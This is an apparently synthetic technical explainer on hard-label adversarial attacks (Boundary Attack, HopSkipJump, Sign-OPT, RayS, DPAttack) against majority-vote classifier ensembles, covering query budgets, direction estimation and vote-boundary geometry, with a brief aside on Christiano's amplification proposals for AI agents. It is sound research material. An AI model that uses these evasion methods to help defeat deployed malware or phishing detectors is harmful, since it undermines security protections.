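# Hard-label attacks on majority-vote ensembles and what vote margins reveal

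## Voting classifiers and what an attacker can see

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. A majority-vote ensemble runs several classifiers (its members) on the same input and returns the label that most of them chose. Engineers build such ensembles because they often make fewer mistakes than their members do alone. Some are used for security tasks, such as detecting malware or phishing pages, where an attacker may benefit from a wrong label. One way to cause such an error is a hard-label attack, in which the attacker submits inputs, sees only the label returned for each, and uses those labels to search for a small change to an input that turns a right answer into a wrong one.

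### Small changes that alter a label

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial example" for an input that has been slightly and deliberately changed to make a classifier mislabel it. They started with photographs that AlexNet, an image-recognition network, labelled correctly, and looked for the smallest change to the pixels they could find that would produce a label they had chosen. In one set of results, the altered photographs look just like the originals to a human, but AlexNet labels all of them "ostrich".

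If x is the original image and x + r the altered one, the perturbation size is the length of r, which is commonly measured in two ways. The Euclidean norm (L2), which Szegedy and colleagues tried to minimise, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. The same change can look small by one measure and large by the other. For example, if pixel values run from 0 to 1, shifting all 784 pixels of a small digit image by 0.25 gives an L-infinity size of 0.25 and an L2 size of 7.

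In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed GoogLeNet's label for a photograph by applying an L-infinity change of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. They explain why such a small change is enough by starting from the weighted sums that a network computes. If each of d inputs moves by ε in whichever direction raises the sum, and the weights have average magnitude m, the sum rises by εmd. This increase grows with the number of inputs, so it can be large for an image with many pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε.

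### The vote

The ensemble has n members, f_1 to f_n. For an input x, the vote count N_k(x) is the number of members that return label k, and the ensemble returns the label with the largest count. This rule is usually called "majority vote", though with more than two labels it is strictly a plurality vote, since the winner may have less than half the votes.

The definition also needs a rule for ties. Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, break ties arbitrarily. A fixed rule, such as choosing the tied label that comes first in the list, always gives the same answer to the same input. Breaking ties at random can give different answers, which an attacker may notice by repeating a query.

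The vote margin M is the leading label's count minus the runner-up's. Each member that switches from the leader to the runner-up lowers the margin by two, so changing the ensemble's label takes at least M/2 + 1 switches, rounding M/2 down (or M/2 if M is even and the tie rule favours the runner-up). A member is pivotal if its switch alone would change the ensemble's label. All four members on the winning side of a 4–3 vote are pivotal, but no member is pivotal in a 6–1 vote.

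*Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) relies on this kind of count in a related problem, where the attacker falsifies labels in the training data. It describes the usual guarantee for such ensembles, which assumes that one false label can alter the vote of one member and then counts how many members the attacker would have to alter. When the attacker changes the input instead, every member receives the same altered image, so one perturbation can change several votes at once and a wide margin does not by itself guarantee anything.

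Most modern classifiers compute a score for each label and return the label with the highest score, so an ensemble can add up or average its members' scores instead of counting their votes. *VotingClassifier*, in the widely used scikit-learn library, offers both options, called "hard" voting (the default) and "soft" voting. The two methods can return different labels. Suppose two members give "cat" a score of 0.55 and a third, nearly certain of "dog", gives cat 0.01. Cat wins the vote 2–1, but its average score is only 0.37, so averaging returns dog.

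Ignoring the members' confidence can help under attack because a fooled network is often very confident. Devvrit and colleagues combined three networks, each trained by a different method to withstand perturbations, and attacked them with full access to their internals. When the ensemble summed the members' raw scores, 51.9% of test images kept their correct label. On those same attacked images, two of the members were still right about two thirds of the time (65.5% and 66.8%), but the third was right only 48.8% of the time, and its scores pulled the sum to the wrong label. With a majority vote, 57.4% of images kept their correct label under the strongest attack the researchers could devise against it. Part of that gap may reflect weaker attacks, since a vote count has no usable gradient and good attacks on it are harder to design. But it is plausible that voting also helped by limiting a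 very confident mistake to one vote.

### Why people vote, and where the argument stops

Voting is useful mainly because a majority can err less often than its individual members. If three members choose between two labels and each has an independent 10% chance of error, the majority is wrong when exactly two members err (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027) or all three do (0.001). Its error rate is therefore 2.8%. With five such members, the rate falls to about 0.9%.

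The general result goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a modern version, in which a majority can reach any error rate δ above zero if each vote is correct with probability p above one half. The number of votes needed grows in proportion to log(1/δ)/(p − ½)², so halving the distance between p and one half quadruples it. If p is below one half, adding voters drives the chance of a correct majority towards zero. For example, three independent members that are each wrong 90% of the time produce a wrong majority 97.2% of the time.

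The majority's error rate depends heavily on whether the members' errors are independent. The three members can each have a 10% error rate and still produce different results when combined. If no two ever err on the same input, the majority is never wrong. If all three err on the same inputs, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and the two extra members don't help. If each pair of members errs together on a separate 5% of inputs and there are no other errors, the majority is wrong 15% of the time, which is worse than using one member.

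An attacker chooses the input and so has some influence over which of these patterns occurs. There is good evidence that networks share weaknesses. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples of handwritten digits for one small network and passed them to a second network with a different layout, which got 20.3% of them wrong. Larger random noise caused no errors in the second network. They also found that adversarial examples carried over to networks trained on separate data. Goodfellow and colleagues tested whether combining models would remove the problem. They trained twelve networks on the same digits from different random starting points. Perturbations aimed at the whole group produced an error rate of 91.1%, and perturbations aimed at a single member still produced 87.9%. They framed the test in terms of averaging rather than voting, but shared errors will hurt either rule.

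An attacker can fool a majority of an ensemble even when its members don't share weaknesses. In *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?* (2020), researchers with full access to four classifiers fooled each of the 15 possible non-empty groups of them while leaving the rest correct, and did so on all 25 images. So an attacker with that much access can choose which members fail, and three out of four is enough to win a vote. Whether an attacker who sees only the ensemble's label can do anything comparable is a separate, harder question.

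Two proposals that Paul Christiano published in October 2016 draw the same distinction between accidental and provoked failure in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Reliability amplification aims to combine copies of an AI agent that usually behaves well, but fails with some small probability ε, into a system that fails less often. Christiano's scheme samples three agents, lets them confer and each propose an action, and then holds an approval vote. In the best case it fails only when two of the three are bad, which has a probability of order ε², the same reduction as in the calculation above. He adds that the scheme breaks down if the bad agent is much more capable than the others. Security amplification deals with inputs that are likely to cause failure, and Christiano measures its success by how difficult such inputs are to find rather than how often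 they come up at random. For this problem he proposed meta-execution instead of voting. In meta-execution, many copies each handle a small piece of the input and none looks at the whole. He later added that it cannot work on its own.

### A ladder of access

How hard it is to find a bad input depends on what the attacker can see. A query is one input sent to the system together with the output it returns. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) distinguishes three levels of access: a white-box attacker sees the whole model, a score-based attacker sees its output scores, and a decision-based (or hard-label) attacker sees only the predicted label. The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the same terms. These levels cover most cases for a single classifier. A voting ensemble has natural levels in between, because it produces votes on the way to its label and its operator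 can choose how much about them to publish. Here is what each level would return for one image when the ensemble's seven members cast four votes for cat, two for dog and one for fox.

| Access | What the attacker receives |
|---|---|
| Label only | "cat" |
| Label with abstention | no answer, if the system requires at least five matching votes |
| Agreement band | "cat, low agreement" |
| Vote fraction | cat 4/7, dog 2/7, fox 1/7 |
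| Each member's vote | member 1 cat, member 2 dog, member 3 cat, and so on |
| Full scores | member 1: cat 0.70, dog 0.20, fox 0.10, and so on |
| White-box access | all of the above, plus the members' parameters and gradients |

At the lowest level of access, which *GuidedRay* (2026) assumes for its hard-label attack, the attacker gets the top label for each query and no scores, gradients, parameters or training data. The attacker does have at least one image that the system already assigns to the target label. The access levels rank only what a query returns, not what the attacker already has or knows. An attacker at the lowest level may still know what kind of models the ensemble's members are, or have similar training data, and could build a substitute ensemble to practise on.

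The rungs are not perfectly ordered. A system that abstains withholds the label that a label-only system would have given, but it also reveals that agreement on this input is low. NIST describes a commercial phishing detector, itself an ensemble, that passes uncertain pages to human analysts; among 4,600 such pages, researchers identified 100 adversarial ones. The people behind them had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring, with no optimised search, which is a reason to read laboratory results with caution. If a system publishes only the winner's share of the vote and there are more than two labels, 4/7 could mean a margin of one or of three, depending on how the other votes split. A system that publishes one averaged score for the whole ensemble doesn't fit the ladder neatly, because an attacker cannot recover the individual votes from an average.

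Chen and colleagues define a quantity S, the highest score among the wrong labels minus the score of the original label, and the attack has succeeded once S is positive. An attacker who sees only labels learns the sign of S. If the scores are vote fractions, S equals −M/n as long as the original label is ahead, where M is the vote margin and n is the number of members, so an attacker who sees the fractions also learns the value of S. That attacker is score-based by definition, though the score is unusually coarse and stays constant until some member changes its vote. Counting the possible outputs gives a rough sense of how much more each kind of output can reveal. With seven members and three labels, a bare label takes one of 3 values, the full set of vote fractions one of 36, and the list of individual votes one of 2,187.

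An attacker who sees more output per query should need fewer queries, and the number of queries is the main constraint on these attacks. Estimates of how many queries an attacker needs with labels alone vary widely. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) gives a figure of up to tens of thousands of very similar queries, while NIST, writing about black-box attacks in general, says recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000. The number depends on the method (the Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump are the standard ones) and on how small a perturbation the attacker requires.

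Two questions remain. The first is whether voting hinders an attacker who sees only labels. Such an attacker can treat the ensemble as a single function without knowing that a vote takes place, so the answer depends on whether that function is harder to search than a single member's. The second is how much more an attacker learns from each additional level of detail about the votes. This matters in practice because random forests and multi-engine malware scanners already routinely publish votes.

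## How an attack works with labels alone

A hard-label attacker learns from each query only whether the system returned a label the attacker wants. Chen and colleagues write this as a function φ. In an untargeted attack, φ(x) is +1 if the system gives x any label other than the original image's correct one, and −1 otherwise. In a targeted attack, φ(x) is +1 only if the system returns a particular wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand.

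Computing φ(x) takes one query and one comparison between two labels, whatever model produced the label. A single network, a random forest and a vote among seven networks all return a label such as "cat", and the attacker checks whether it is correct. Every method described below therefore works unchanged against a majority-vote ensemble.

The attacker tries to find the input closest to the original image x* for which φ is +1. Near x*, almost all queries return −1 because small changes rarely alter the label, so they don't show which direction to move. Small changes produce both answers only near the decision boundary. Most hard-label attacks therefore start from an input that is far from x* and already wrongly labelled, then move toward x*.

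Reaching the boundary from such a start takes few queries. The attacker queries the midpoint of the straight line between the wrongly labelled input and x*, keeps whichever half has different labels at its two ends, and repeats. Each query halves the interval, so ten queries locate a crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. But the crossing on an arbitrary line usually lies far from x*. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) point out in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* that searching along a random direction gives perturbations orders of magnitude larger than those of attackers with more access. Most of a hard-label attack's queries go into finding a better direction.

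### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack, which they describe as the first effective hard-label method for large networks and natural images. For an untargeted attack, the attacker draws images of random noise until the system gives one a wrong label, then starts from that image. For a targeted attack, the attacker can start from any image that the system already assigns to the target label.

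Each round then begins with a sideways step. The attacker draws a random direction, scales it to a small fraction δ of the current distance from x*, and adjusts it so that the new point is as far from x* as the old one. The attacker then takes a smaller step straight towards x*, which shortens the distance by a fraction ε. If the system still returns a wrong label, the attacker keeps the new point. Otherwise, the attacker discards it and draws a new direction.

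The attacker can tune both step lengths from the labels alone. A smooth boundary is nearly flat at small scales, so about half of short sideways steps from a point on it should end on the wrong-label side. If far fewer than half do, the steps are too long and the attacker shortens δ; if half or more do, the attacker lengthens it. The attacker also shortens ε when too many inward steps fail, and stops once ε is close to zero.

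On 250 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, the Boundary Attack fooled the network ResNet-50 with a median squared change of 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ per pixel value. DeepFool and the Carlini & Wagner attack, two white-box attacks with full access to the network, achieved 0.75 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. The Boundary Attack matched them using only labels, but it needed about 1.2 million queries per image to converge, while DeepFool needed 7 evaluations of the network and 37 of its gradient. Brendel and colleagues add that a change too small for people to notice takes far fewer queries. In one targeted example, after about 10,000 queries, the picture was clearly a cat to a human, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

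The Boundary Attack also worked on networks trained by defensive distillation, a method that leaves white-box attackers with gradients close to zero. A standard gradient attack failed outright on these networks. With distillation, the Boundary Attack's median squared perturbation rose from 0.0036 to 0.0042 on handwritten digits and from 5.6 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. By the same reasoning, a vote count's lack of a usable gradient does not hinder a hard-label attacker.

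### HopSkipJump

A rejected step in the Boundary Attack costs a query and leaves nothing behind, even though it revealed that a certain direction leads back to the correct label. Chen and colleagues designed HopSkipJump to use those answers too. The attack starts from a wrongly labelled input and repeats a round of three operations:

1. **Binary search.** The attacker moves the current point towards x* until it sits just on the wrong-label side of the boundary. Call this point x_t, where t is the number of the round.
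2. **Direction estimate.** The attacker queries many small random changes to x_t and combines the answers into an estimate of the direction that leads most directly away from the correct label.
3. **Step.** The attacker moves from x_t in that direction, and the next round's binary search brings the point back to the boundary.

Stepping away from x* helps the attacker get closer to it because the step changes the line along which the next binary search runs. Suppose the boundary is flat, x* lies 1 unit from it, and x_t lies on the boundary 3 units from the point nearest to x*. If the attacker steps 1 unit straight out from the boundary and then returns along the line towards x*, the new crossing is 1.5 units from that nearest point.

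To estimate the direction, the attacker draws B random vectors u of length 1, queries x_t + δu for each (δ is now the length of these small trial changes), and averages the products φ(x_t + δu)u. This adds the directions that give a wrong label and subtracts those that give the correct one. A single vector is nearly useless because most of it runs along the boundary. Over many queries, the parts along the boundary tend to cancel, while the parts that point across it add up.

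The binary search never lands exactly on the boundary, so one answer usually comes up more often than the other, and the surplus adds noise. To reduce it, Chen and colleagues subtract the average answer, which they call a baseline, before combining the vectors. If 80 of 100 changes return +1 and 20 return −1, the average is 0.6, so each +1 counts as 0.4 and each −1 as −1.6, which gives the rarer answer more weight. Chen and colleagues prove that the baseline lowers the variance of the estimate once the expected answer is large enough compared with 1/√B.

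The step length in round t is ‖x_t − x*‖/√t, the current distance to the original divided by the square root of the round number. If the step lands on the correct-label side, the attacker halves it and tries again until φ is +1. Halving must eventually succeed because the step starts from a point that is already wrongly labelled.

The remaining settings determine how many queries a round uses. Round t uses 100√t random changes, so later rounds use more queries and get better estimates. For attacks that minimise the L2 size, δ is the current distance divided by d, the number of pixel values, and the binary search stops at a relative precision of d^(−3/2). A CIFAR-10 image has d = 3,072, so each binary search takes about 18 queries. An ImageNet photograph has 49 times as many pixel values but needs only about 26 queries. The direction estimate uses most of the queries in a round, and a budget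 of 1,000 queries is enough for roughly five rounds on CIFAR-10.

A second version of HopSkipJump minimises the L-infinity size. It replaces each coordinate of the estimated direction with its sign, so every pixel value moves by the same amount. On the way back to x*, it limits every pixel's change to a common maximum instead of following a straight line.

### What the theorems assume and prove

Theorem 1 in Chen and colleagues' paper shows that an idealised version of the attack converges in a problem with two classes. S is the score of the best wrong label minus the score of the original one. The theorem assumes that S is twice differentiable, that its gradient changes at a limited rate and stays away from zero on the boundary, and that the attacker knows this gradient exactly. The step length is ‖x_t − x*‖ × t^(−q), with q strictly between ½ and 1. Under these conditions, the line from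 x* to x_t approaches a right angle with the boundary. Specifically, 1 − r_t is at most a constant times t^(q−1), where r_t is the cosine of the angle between that line and the gradient.

The nearest point on the boundary has this right-angle property, but points further away can have it too, so the theorem doesn't guarantee the smallest possible perturbation. It also doesn't quite cover the algorithm. The attack divides by √t, presumably because the bound shrinks fastest as q approaches ½, but the theorem excludes q = ½ itself. A real attacker also has only an estimate of the gradient.

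Theorem 2 deals with that estimate. If x_t lies exactly on the boundary and the gradient of S is Lipschitz with constant L nearby (it changes by at most L times the distance moved), then the cosine of the angle between the expected estimate and the true gradient is at least

1 − 9L²δ²d² / (8‖∇S(x_t)‖²).

As δ shrinks, the bound approaches 1, so the estimate has no systematic error in the limit. The factor d² explains why the attack makes δ proportional to 1/d. But the bound describes the average over all possible random draws, and an attacker with 100 queries gets only one draw.

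### How accurate one estimate is

Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021), in *PopSkipJump*, which adapts HopSkipJump to noisy labels, worked out how good a single estimate is likely to be. If the labels are noiseless and the boundary is locally flat, the expected cosine between the estimated direction and the true one is about

1/√(1 + (d − 1)/(n a²)),

where n is the number of queries and a² = 2/π for a point on the boundary.

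To derive the formula, let each random change be a vector whose d coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and choose the axes so that the first coordinate points straight across the boundary. The returned label depends only on the sign of that coordinate, so multiplying the change by φ turns the first coordinate into its absolute value, which averages √(2/π), or about 0.80. The other d − 1 coordinates don't affect the label, so they remain noise. After averaging over n queries, each has variance 1/n, and together they contribute a squared length of about (d − 1)/n. The cosine is the first coordinate of the averaged vector divided by the vector's length, which gives the formula.

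For a CIFAR-10 image with d = 3,072, the expected cosine is about 0.14 with 100 queries and 0.41 with 1,000. The corresponding angles are about 82 and 66 degrees, and an estimate at 90 degrees would be worthless. Reaching a cosine of 0.9 would take more than 20,000 queries. For an ImageNet photograph, 1,000 queries give a cosine of only 0.06.

Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, study a similar estimate in which the random directions are all at right angles to one another. They find that the mean squared cosine is (1 + (2/π)(n − 1))/d. Its square root is 0.14 for 100 queries and 0.46 for 1,000, which supports the numbers above. The figure for 1,000 queries is slightly higher than with independent directions because no two directions overlap.

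An attacker doesn't need accurate directions, however. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues multiplied HopSkipJump's queries per round by factors of up to five. Each round then made more progress, but progress per query barely changed, so many steps in rough directions worked about as well as fewer steps in better ones. The researchers concluded that their formula is not essential to the attack's efficiency. It is still useful for showing how little an attacker can learn about a direction from a label when there are thousands of pixel values.

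### HopSkipJump's early results

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that a 20-layer ResNet classified correctly. The table gives the median L2 size of each untargeted attack's perturbations after a given number of queries.

| Queries | Boundary Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 5,000 | 2.34 | 0.21 |
| 20,000 | 0.27 | 0.13 |

A size of 0.56 means an average change of less than 3 steps on the usual 0–255 scale. HopSkipJump's perturbations were about a fifth the size of the Boundary Attack's at 1,000 queries, a tenth at 5,000 and half at 20,000. HopSkipJump's main advantage is therefore speed. In a noiseless comparison on handwritten digits, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that the Boundary Attack ended with perturbations about a quarter smaller, but it used a median of 27,560 queries, compared with 12,844 for HopSkipJump.

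Larger images and targeted attacks require many more queries to reach a small perturbation. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump reached a median L2 perturbation size of 0.84 after 20,000 queries in untargeted attacks and 10.95 in targeted ones. Targeted attacks are harder partly because only one of the 999 wrong labels counts as a success. Chen and colleagues suggest that the starting image also matters, because an arbitrary picture from the target class can lead the search to a poor stopping point.

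A network's training can matter more than the query budget. On a digit classifier trained on adversarial examples, HopSkipJump succeeded on only 11.0% of images at an L-infinity size of 0.3, even with 50,000 queries. BIM, a white-box attack that uses gradients, succeeded on only 7.4%, so HopSkipJump's lack of gradients doesn't seem to explain its low success rate.

### Searching over directions

Another family of attacks treats the same problem as a search over directions from x*. For any direction v, let g(v) be the distance at which the label first becomes wrong. The attacker looks for the direction with the smallest g(v). Unlike the yes-or-no label, g(v) varies continuously in most places, so ordinary optimisation methods apply, but each measurement of g(v) takes a full binary search.

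Opt (2019) measures g in the current direction and in slightly different ones, then uses the differences to update the direction. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Chen and colleagues, its median L2 perturbation sizes were 2.07, 0.77 and 0.29 at the three query budgets. Its perturbations were smaller than the Boundary Attack's at first, but larger than HopSkipJump's throughout.

Sign-OPT (2020) saves most of those queries by checking only whether the boundary is nearer in a new direction. The attacker makes one query at the current distance g(v) along the new direction. If the label there is wrong, the boundary is nearer in that direction, and if the label is correct, it is further away. The attacker multiplies each random change of direction by the sign of its effect on g, adds up the results, typically for 200 changes, and then turns v to reduce g. This estimate is very close to HopSkipJump's,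 with one bit per random direction and much the same limit on accuracy.

RayS (2020) minimises the L-infinity size of the perturbation without estimating a gradient. It considers only directions in which every pixel value moves up or down by the same amount. Liu, Zhang and colleagues describe the search in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026). The attacker starts by moving all the values up, then reverses one half of the image, then the other, then each quarter, each eighth and so on, keeping a reversal only if it brings the boundary closer. Working with blocks helps because neighbouring pixels often need to move the same way. RayS uses few queries, but Xu and colleagues note that it handles only untargeted L-infinity attacks.

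### Query costs in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has improved both the search and its starting point. Xu and colleagues added momentum to the search over directions, so each update also uses earlier ones, and the attacker estimates the gradient at a point slightly ahead. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the gap to the best value of g shrinks in proportion to 1/T² after T rounds, and they report better query efficiency than 13 earlier attacks on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. A variant also uses information from substitute models that the attacker runs locally, which requires more than label access.

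Liu and colleagues focused on choosing a better first direction. Without using any queries, their attack, DPAttack, measures how strongly the original photograph varies at coarse and fine scales, generates random noise with the same profile, and takes the sign of that noise at each pixel as its first direction. On ResNet-50, the median L-infinity distance to the boundary along this direction was 0.069, compared with 0.341 for ordinary Gaussian noise. DPAttack then refines the direction much as RayS does, but it reverses patches that follow the noise pattern instead of fixed halves and quarters.

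In the main test, an attack on ResNet-50 succeeded if it caused a wrong label by changing the image by an L-infinity size of at most 0.05. The table shows success rates for 200 ImageNet photographs. ADBA, the strongest earlier method in the test, resembles RayS but compares two candidate directions at a time, which avoids a full binary search for each. The DPAttack figures are for the version that chooses its patch size during the attack.

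| Query limit | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55.0% |
| 100 | 25.0% | 49.5% | 66.0% |
| 500 | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92.0% |
| 1,000 | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An ordinary image classifier can thus fail within a few dozen queries. Liu and colleagues also tried four commercial image-labelling services at the same perturbation size, and this version of DPAttack succeeded on 75% to 100% of images, with median query counts of 21 to 23. The permitted perturbation size of 0.05 is fairly generous, at nearly 13 steps out of 255. The gap between the methods also largely closes by 1,000 queries. Much of DPAttack's advantage when few queries are allowed probably comes from its starting direction, which for many images already gives a perturbation close to the permitted size.

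The comparison with HopSkipJump in the same experiment is harder to trust. Liu and colleagues report that it succeeded on only 21% of images with 5,000 queries. Yet Chen and colleagues found a median L-infinity perturbation of 0.017 at that budget, also for a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, so at least half of their perturbations were well within the 0.05 limit. The two tests used different images and possibly different settings, but a gap this large suggests that the newer experiment ran a weak form of HopSkipJump. The comparisons with RayS and ADBA are more informative.

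Networks trained on adversarial examples remain much harder to attack, and five years of improvements to the search have made little difference. With a limit of 1,000 queries, RayS succeeded on 44.5% of images for such a network on ImageNet and 20.5% for one on CIFAR-10, while the newer DPAttack succeeded on 48.5% and 21.0%.

Targeted attacks also take enough queries that researchers are still developing new methods, such as *GuidedRay* in September 2026. Chen and colleagues found that HopSkipJump needed 10,000 to 20,000 queries to reach a target label on ImageNet with changes people couldn't see. Differences in the attacker's goal and the change allowed help explain why NIST's figure of under 1,000 queries and the other estimate of tens of thousands can both be reasonable. A few hundred queries are often enough to get any wrong label from an ordinary network under a moderate L-infinity limit,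 but getting a chosen label with an invisible change can take a hundred times as many.

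## The decision boundary of a majority vote

Most of the query counts above come from attacks on single networks. The same attacks can be run on a majority vote without modification, but the vote changes the shape of the decision boundary. HopSkipJump depends on that shape when it estimates a direction and steps along it.

For two labels and an odd number of members, n, we can give each member i a score S_i that is positive where the member returns the wrong label and negative where it returns the right one. The ensemble is wrong when at least (n + 1)/2 of these scores are positive, which happens exactly when the median score is positive. The ensemble's boundary is therefore where the median score is zero. Since the median is always some member's score, every point on the ensemble's boundary also lies on a member's boundary.

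A member's boundary affects the returned label only where the other n − 1 members split evenly. Everywhere else, the other members already decide the vote, so a hard-label attacker who crosses that member's boundary sees no change in the label.

The ensemble's boundary is thus made up of pieces of its members' boundaries. On each piece, one pivotal member is about to change its vote. Other members may be pivotal too, but their boundaries are too far away for a tiny change to the input to switch their votes. When the attacker queries small random changes around such a point, only the nearby member's vote can change, so the ensemble gives the same answers that member would give alone. HopSkipJump's estimate then approximates the normal of that member's boundary, the direction perpendicular to it. The accuracy formula from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues still applies, with no term for the number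 of members.

### Three members in the plane

In an invented example, a three-member ensemble classifies inputs with two pixel values, x1 and x2. All three members are right at the original input, (0,0). Member 1 is wrong when x1 exceeds 1, member 2 when x2 exceeds 1, and member 3 when x1 + x2 exceeds 3. The ensemble's boundary has four straight pieces.

| Piece of the boundary | Member about to switch | Other two votes |
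|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 = 3, as far as (1,2) | 3 | member 1 right, member 2 wrong |
| x1 = 1, from (1,2) to (1,1) | 1 | member 2 wrong, member 3 right |
| x2 = 1, from (1,1) to (2,1) | 2 | member 1 wrong, member 3 right |
| x1 + x2 = 3, from (2,1) onwards | 3 | member 1 wrong, member 2 right |

Member 1's boundary is a vertical line, but only a segment of length 1 affects the vote. The point on that line closest to the original input is (1,0), which is not on the ensemble's boundary because members 2 and 3 both still classify it correctly.

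### How far away a wrong majority must be

Let d_i be the distance from the original input to the nearest input that member i gets wrong, and suppose all n members classify the original correctly. Any perturbation r that produces a wrong majority must then be at least as long as the (n + 1)/2-th smallest d_i. This is because at least (n + 1)/2 members are wrong at the perturbed input, and for each of them d_i is at most the length of r.

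With n odd, that is the median distance. The proof does not depend on the shape of the members' boundaries, so it holds for deep networks and decision trees, and for both L-infinity and L2. Measured by distance, an ensemble is at least as hard to fool as its median member, but it can be easier to fool than its most robust one.

In the example, the members' distances are 1, 1 and 3/√2, or about 2.12. The second smallest is 1, so the bound is 1. The nearest point where a majority is wrong is the corner (1,1), at a distance of √2, or about 1.41. An attacker would have to move further to fool member 3 alone than to fool the ensemble.

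The bound is exact only if one perturbation of that length fools a majority of members at once. Otherwise the true distance is larger. In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) point out that equally accurate classifiers can have very different boundaries, so noise that fools one may have no effect on another. For two flat boundaries at distance 1 whose normals form an angle θ, the nearest input that fools both is 1/cos(θ/2) away. This distance is 1 if the normals coincide, 1.41 at 90 degrees and 2 at 120 degrees. If the normals are opposite, no input fools both. With seven members, all at distance 1 and with normals at right angles to one another, an attacker must move the input a distance of 2 to fool four of them.

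Real networks probably fall nearer the lower end of this range than random directions would suggest, because perturbations made for one network often fool others. How near they fall depends on the ensemble's members, so the bound alone doesn't determine it.

Computing the exact distance to the boundary can be hard, even for an attacker who has every member's parameters. Perdomo and Singer show that n members with k labels divide the inputs into kⁿ regions, one for each possible list of votes (some may be empty), and that these regions are convex if the members are linear. With seven linear members and two labels, a computer can quickly find the nearest input that fools all the members of a group of four, repeat this for all 35 possible groups, and take the closest result. With 101 members, there are about 2 × 10²⁹ groups of 51. Perdomo and Singer prove that deciding whether a perturbation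 of limited size can fool a given share of linear members is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently as the number of members grows. An attacker who accepts a slightly longer perturbation can often avoid this search.

With more than two labels, switching a majority of the members may not be enough to change the ensemble's output. If all n members are initially correct, an attacker still has to switch at least (n + 1)/2 of them, because with fewer switches the correct label keeps its majority. But with seven members and three labels, four wrong votes that split 2–2 lose to the three correct ones, so the attacker has to make the four wrong members agree or switch a fifth.

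If the members disagree on the original input, at least ⌊M/2⌋ + 1 of them must change their votes, where M is the vote margin and ties are ignored. The bound is then the smallest distance at which that many members each have a different label within that distance. In the earlier example of four votes for cat, two for dog and one for fox, M is 2, so at least two members must change, and the bound is the second smallest of the members' distances to a different label.

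### Running HopSkipJump on the example

Suppose an attacker starts at (1,1.5), on member 1's piece of the boundary and 1.80 from the original, and learns the exact normal in every round. Under the rules of Chen and colleagues, the first step is as long as that distance, so the attacker moves to (2.80,1.5). The line from there back to the original at (0,0) meets the boundary at (1.87,1), on member 2's piece and 2.12 from the original. The next step therefore goes upwards, and the line back meets member 1's piece again. The last column shows the same attack on member 1 alone.

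| Rounds completed | Point on the ensemble's boundary | Distance, ensemble | Distance, member 1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1.5) | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 1 | (1.87, 1) | 2.12 | 1.13 |
| 2 | (1, 1.34) | 1.67 | 1.04 |
| 3 | (1.47, 1) | 1.78 | 1.02 |
| 4 | (1, 1.29) | 1.63 | 1.01 |

The attacker gets within 1% of the minimum distance after four rounds against one flat boundary. Against the vote, it zigzags between two members' pieces of the boundary, and the distance rises every second round. HopSkipJump doesn't prevent this because it checks only that each step ends on the wrong-label side. The zigzag shrinks as the steps get shorter. Continuing the calculation gives a distance of 1.57 after ten rounds, and after a hundred the attacker is still between 3% and 4% above the minimum of 1.41.

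This example shows that a vote can slow the attack even when each direction estimate is perfect. Because it has only two dimensions and no estimation noise, it doesn't measure how much the zigzag slows an attack on photographs. On a CIFAR-10 image, an estimate from 100 queries is typically 82 degrees away from the true normal, and that noise may matter more than which member's normal the attacker is following.

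### What happens at a corner

Where two pieces of the boundary meet, small changes to the input can switch either member, and the estimate becomes a mixture of their normals. At (1,1) the ensemble is wrong only if members 1 and 2 are both wrong. Let u1 and u2 be the two coordinates of a random change, each with variance 1. Half of the time u2 is positive and member 2 is wrong, so the label depends on the sign of u1 and the product φu1 averages 0.80, as it would on a flat boundary. The other half of the time member 2 is right, so the label is right whatever u1 is, and φu1 averages zero. The overall average is therefore 0.40, and by symmetry φu2 has the same average. The estimate points along the diagonal, midway between the normals, and its length is 0.56 instead of the 0.80 it would have on a flat boundary.

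At a corner where k boundaries meet at right angles and all k members must be wrong, only one random change in 2ᵏ returns a wrong label, so the signal is weaker and harder to pick out from the noise. Even with its baseline correction, HopSkipJump needs about (2ᵏ − 1)/k times as many queries there as at a single boundary for an equally accurate estimate, which is 1.5 times as many for two members and 3.75 times for four.

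However, an attacker will seldom be close enough to a corner for this to matter. HopSkipJump's random changes are 1/d as long as the current distance to the original, and only about 1/√d of their length points across any particular boundary. For a CIFAR-10 image, the mixing zone is therefore only around 1/170,000 as wide as the distance to the original. Outside this zone, the attacker gets one member's normal, as in the table.

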